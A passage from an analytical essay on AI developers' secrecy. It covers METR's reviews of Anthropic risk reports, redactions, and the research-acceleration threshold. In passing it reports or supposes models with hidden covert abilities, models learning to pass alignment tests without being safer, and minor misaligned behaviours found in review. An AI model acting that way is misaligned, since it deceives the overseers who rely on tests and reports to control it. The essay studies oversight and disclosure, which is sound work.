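Very little of this ignorance comes from mechanistic opacity, since a perfect account of Claude's activations wouldn't show whether hiring or AI had made Anthropic's researchers faster. Anthropic might find out by limiting some teams to older models for a few months and comparing their progress with that of similar teams, although this would slow the company somewhat. Better tests of open-ended work would also help. These questions belong to T − D in the earlier sum, but answering them requires better measurement, which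 neither access nor interpretability provides.

The uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic has tied safety commitments to the answer. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks the company has already crossed it.

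METR's figures can't show whether progress passed the policy's threshold, because a true rate of 1.3 would be well below it and a rate of 3 would be far above it. METR also compared recent progress with the average for an earlier period, which may have been slower than the fastest sustained rate in the policy. Its estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. Publishing the redacted evidence might bring outsiders closer to METR's view, but Anthropic would still have to decide under uncertainty.

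### Whether the redactions are justified

Anthropic gives two general reasons for withholding safety information from the public: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The claim that the redacted details could speed up other developers' work combines a commercial reason with a safety one. A method for faster AI research could also help careless competitors, so even people who distrust Anthropic's motives might not want it published.

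The same facts can be both trade secrets and evidence of danger. If a method is making research much faster, it is valuable to a rival for the same reason that it is alarming to a regulator. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Both companies are also preparing for possible share sales at very high valuations, so they have a financial reason to dislike a worrying report even if it reveals nothing a competitor could use.

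The contracts don't separate these motives well. Anthropic's stated reason for redacting covers only information that would help its rivals, but it had the right to redact any non-public information, including embarrassing test results. METR's right to disclose important redactions is the main protection against abuse. It has become stronger since the spring, when METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant, but it still depends on an evaluator that wants the company to invite it back.

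A narrower right to redact would help. The company could be required to show that disclosing each redacted detail would help a rival or an attacker, and a second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, could decide disputes. OpenAI's pilot has a partial equivalent, since Transluce can take disagreements over redactions to the Safety and Security Committee. That committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it is not an outside judge because it is part of the foundation's board.

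These reasons for redaction also apply much less to a reader who will keep the report confidential than to the public. The proposed federal law described earlier would let officials obtain a licensed assessor's unredacted report. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the assessment, and he supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress could obtain the analysis of bottlenecks by subpoena, but it would need its own experts to weigh evidence that METR and Anthropic both found ambiguous.

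## Does developers' own ignorance make secrecy harmless?

If the people who hold the evidence can't agree on what it means, keeping it from everyone else may seem to do little damage. Someone defending corporate secrecy could argue as follows:

1. Secrecy harms oversight only if the hidden information would help someone judge the system.
2. To judge a frontier model, an overseer needs to know how it produces its behaviour, because only that would show what it will do next.
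3. Developers do not know how their own models produce their behaviour.
4. Their files therefore can't contain what the overseer needs, and opening them would reveal little.

Decision theory gives the first premise a more exact form. Let s be whatever the disclosure reveals, a the action the overseer takes (such as allowing a release or delaying it) and u a measure of how well things turn out. Then

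value of disclosure = E[ maxₐ E(u | s, a) ] − maxₐ E(u | a)

The first term is the average outcome when the overseer chooses after seeing s, and the second is the best average she can achieve without seeing it. The difference is zero if she would take the same action whatever s turned out to be. A defender of secrecy therefore only has to show that nothing in the files would change a decision, even if they contain information.

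Developers have conceded much of the third premise. Amodei's 2025 statement that they do not understand their own systems is the best-known admission, and Anthropic has since made more specific ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. It also warned that, as Claude does more of the work, the company may lose sight of processes that people then find hard to understand and control. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so some of these warnings may be overcautious, but the November addition describes something that had already occurred.

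In the misalignment section of its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic makes eight main claims, four of which concern misalignment it calls "unknown". Among the limitations, it acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish wrote in November that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much".

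### Knowing what happened without knowing why

The second premise is the weak one, because overseers need many facts that have nothing to do with how a network works. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left them off for conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. A regulator who learned this could order the company to turn them on, and could ask who had access in the meantime, without knowing anything about the models' activations.

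Anthropic itself disclosed the lapse in the August report, where it also revealed an unreleased model it calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that this model appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that the company does not plan to release it. An overseer who didn't know Model 2 existed could not have asked about it.

Even the admissions about acceleration have little to do with mechanistic opacity. Anthropic recognised a speed-up late because much of its evidence arrives late. Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the company has done the research that produced it. A developer in that position still has measurements to disclose, even though they are incomplete.

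The premise is much more plausible for questions about untested situations, where better knowledge of the mechanism might be the only thing that helps.

### The August report in public and in private

The best way to test the harmlessness argument is to compare what a developer published with what it wrote in private. METR could do this for the August report, which covers the period up to 15 July 2026. The report's section on automated research addresses the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy, which requires that progress has doubled and that AI plausibly caused the doubling. Zinner adds that the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

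Brinsa quotes both versions of the report. SiliconANGLE adds that Anthropic's public statement expressed less confidence than before that it was below the threshold.

| | Public version | Private version | METR's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI was speeding up progress | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Central estimate just below 2, and more likely too high than too low | 1.97 on one leading indicator, calculated from the private figures |
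| Whether progress had doubled | Not yet, with less confidence than before | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" | Plausibly, by 15 July |

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. They differed only modestly on whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR thought it plausible that it had, but most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

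That suggestion seems right. A factor of 1.2 is also less than 2, and a reader of the public version could not tell whether the truth was closer to 1.2 or 1.97. Anthropic would have gained a fifth of the extra speed that the threshold requires at 1.2, and nearly all of it at 1.97. Someone deciding how soon to prepare for the threshold would act differently in the two cases, so by the formula above the private estimate had value, even though it was uncertain.

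The comparison is imperfect because METR reviewed the section during its larger assessment of acceleration at Anthropic. It had seen far more private data than the report contained, and some of that may have influenced its judgement. But the private report alone would probably have been enough, since Anthropic had written there that a factor above 2 was plausible.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had stated in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, so the announcement doesn't show that METR was right about July. But it does undermine the second premise of the harmlessness argument. Nobody can explain the inner workings of a model that doesn't exist yet, but Anthropic forecast how such models would perform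 and relied on the forecasts for a safety decision. Under its policy, meeting the threshold requires new measures, including recording all critical development work and using AI to look for worrying behaviour by staff and other AI systems. If a forecast is good enough for that, it would also be useful to a regulator. Yet forecasts for future models are among the evidence that Anthropic kept METR from publishing.

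Private evidence also seems to have changed some expert opinions. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz hardly changed his mind, because the companies had long been saying in public that progress was speeding up. The assessment was most informative for people who had discounted those statements. They had some reason to do so, since a company preparing to sell shares benefits from appearing to make rapid progress.

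### Reviews that left the verdict unchanged

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give more support to the argument that secrecy is harmless. Two from early 2026 concerned Claude Opus 4.6. For the first, on sabotage by the model, METR received a version of Anthropic's report that included five passages withheld from the public. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". In the other, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR also agreed that the risk was very low.

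METR based that agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6, and on the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field since its release. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. Anthropic's evidence came partly from a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the possible answers too coarse and the framing poor, and that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

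Access to private material did not move METR from calling a risk low to calling it high in any of these three reviews, and defenders of secrecy can fairly point to this. But METR thought the risk was low in all three cases, and new evidence is least likely to change a decision that isn't close. The private wording did matter in the dispute about the August threshold, which was close.

The terms of a review also affect how much weight its agreement deserves. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it. The company made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication, but when a company can block a review, readers have to wonder whether it would have allowed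 a harsher one.

### What others can find in the same material

METR's reviews suggest that outsiders can learn more from a developer's files than the developer did, contrary to the assumption behind the harmlessness argument. The miscounted survey answer was a small mistake, but Anthropic had missed it despite having all the responses. In the sabotage review, METR noted some minor misaligned behaviours that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected there were more. METR had used its own tests and outside research as well as private material, so disclosure may have contributed less to this finding than to the first. Searching the training data also helped teams in the 2025 auditing game.

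Outsiders can also estimate AI's effect on a developer's productivity from a single published figure. Anthropic disclosed that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models. In all of them, AI coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with it.

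Cotra reasoned in the opposite direction, from METR's finding that overall progress had roughly doubled. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. If only the methods have speeded up, they must be improving more than twice as fast to double the total, and Cotra puts the factor at 2 to 3. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is

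R = L^½ × C^½

With C unchanged, making R two to three times larger requires L to be four to nine times larger. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. The agreement may be partly luck, since the answer depends heavily on the balance between labour and computing. If labour counted for two-thirds, the same range for R would require L to be only about 2.8 to 5.2 times larger.

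Neither calculation shows that Anthropic overlooked anything. But because the company published its figures, other people can now check them against each other and dispute the assumptions.

### Ignorance as a reason for outside checks

A developer that doesn't understand its model can still assure the public that the model is safe, but only on the basis of tests and judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this makes openness more important. The study of whether AI systems might escape human control has no settled methods, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. When a model does well on a test of its alignment, it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or only taught it to pass. In a mature field, an inspector's certificate can replace the evidence because people know what the inspector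 checked. AI safety has no such certificate yet, so other researchers need the evidence itself to develop better standards.

Evidence also tends to matter more when people are unsure. Suppose a log entry is three times as likely if a model is dangerous as if it is safe. The entry would raise an overseer's estimate of the chance of danger from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent, or from 50 per cent to 75 per cent. A developer that pleads ignorance places itself closer to the second case, where a single fact can most affect a decision.

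METR wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Model 2 is unreleased and the public has never used it, so nobody can draw the same reassurance about it. The nearest substitute is the record of what it did inside Anthropic, which only Anthropic holds.

This reply is limited because outside evaluators don't understand the networks either and cannot supply the knowledge that the developer lacks. They can still work out which parts of a safety claim rest on measurements and which on opinion, as METR did with the staff survey. If too much rests on opinion, the sensible response may be to delay the model, and an evaluator's approval would be a poor reason to release it anyway.

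### When disclosure rewards not looking

If a developer must disclose what it knows, it can avoid bad news by not finding out. Suppose a test costs t and has a chance π of revealing a serious fault. Learning about the fault early is worth B to the company, and having to disclose it costs L in lost customers, delays and lawsuits. The expected gain from running the test is

πB − t, if the company can keep the result private

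π(B − L) − t, if it must disclose the result

Suppose a test costs $1 million, with π = 0.1, B = $40 million and L = $35 million (all invented figures). A company gains $3 million on average by testing if it can keep the result private, but loses $500,000 on average if it must publish the result, so a company that must publish would rather not run the test.

| Rule | Average gain from running the test |
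|---|---|
| The company may keep the result private | $3 million |
| It must publish the result | −$0.5 million |
| It must tell only a regulator, which reduces L to $10 million | $2 million |
| It must publish, and an outside evaluator has an even chance of finding and publishing the fault anyway | $1.25 million |

The last row is positive because skipping the test no longer protects the company. If an outsider finds the fault half the time, a company that doesn't test still loses $1.75 million on average (0.1 × 0.5 × $35 million), more than the $0.5 million it loses by testing. So a duty to disclose works better when outsiders can look for faults too. A confidential report to a regulator also keeps most of the incentive to test, though the public learns less.

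California's rule on risks from internal use covers only the assessments a developer has chosen to make, so it allows this kind of avoidance. Requiring particular tests would help, but a company could still run them badly. A survey with few respondents and coarse answers will often miss a problem, and an outsider can't easily tell whether its designers were hurried, inexperienced or hoping for that result.

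Anthropic's threshold is better designed in this respect. In the wording Zinner quotes, the threshold is met when the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling. Anthropic therefore can't delay the safety measures simply by waiting for slow benchmark results, although it still decides for itself what it expects.

It is unclear how often developers avoid knowledge on purpose, because a company need not record a test it decided against. The August report is some evidence against the most cynical view. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found a good deal of alarming information in the report's 186 pages that Anthropic did not have to disclose, and thought moderately better of the company, assuming it had not silently left out the worst. If other readers react similarly, candour harms a developer's reputation less than it may fear. But most press coverage led with the company's decision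 to raise its estimate of misalignment risk, and a rival that published nothing would have avoided such headlines.

### The kinds of secrecy that cost least

The argument that secrecy is harmless is closest to true when a developer withholds raw weights from someone who has no tools to study them. A regulator who received a drive holding hundreds of billions of numbers, but had neither the hardware to run them nor staff trained in interpretability, would learn almost nothing about the model's behaviour and would have to guard the drive against thieves. A bulk recording of activations would be about as uninformative, so mechanistic opacity removes most of the harm of withholding either from such a regulator.

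Companies can evidently withhold some details without misleading anyone about the risk. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff compared drafts with and without redactions and found the redactions justified on balance. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that it knew of no redacted information important to its conclusions beyond what it had noted.

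Publishing uncertain estimates can also create false confidence. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as last year, although METR's own range was wide. This risk is a fair objection to publishing a number without its range, but a weaker objection to publishing both, and it hardly applies to a regulator who can ask questions.

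| What the developer withholds | Does using it require an understanding of the network? | Is the secrecy harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, from someone who can't run them | Yes | Nearly |
| Weights, from an evaluator with hardware | Not for testing or retraining the model | No |
| Bulk activations without tools for reading them | Yes | Nearly, for now |
| Details of a training method | Not for a specialist | Sometimes, if a summary covers the risk |
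| An internal estimate or forecast close to a safety threshold | No | No |
| Whether a safeguard was running | No | No |
| The existence of a stronger unreleased model | No | No |

The two entries marked "nearly" depend on what overseers can do with the material, which could change. An evaluator who obtains computing power can run the weights immediately, and better interpretability tools might one day make old activations readable. A developer that deletes a model after an incident could destroy evidence that nobody can interpret today but an investigator could use in a few years. Requiring developers to keep such models in secure storage would preserve that evidence without giving anyone outside the company access to it now.
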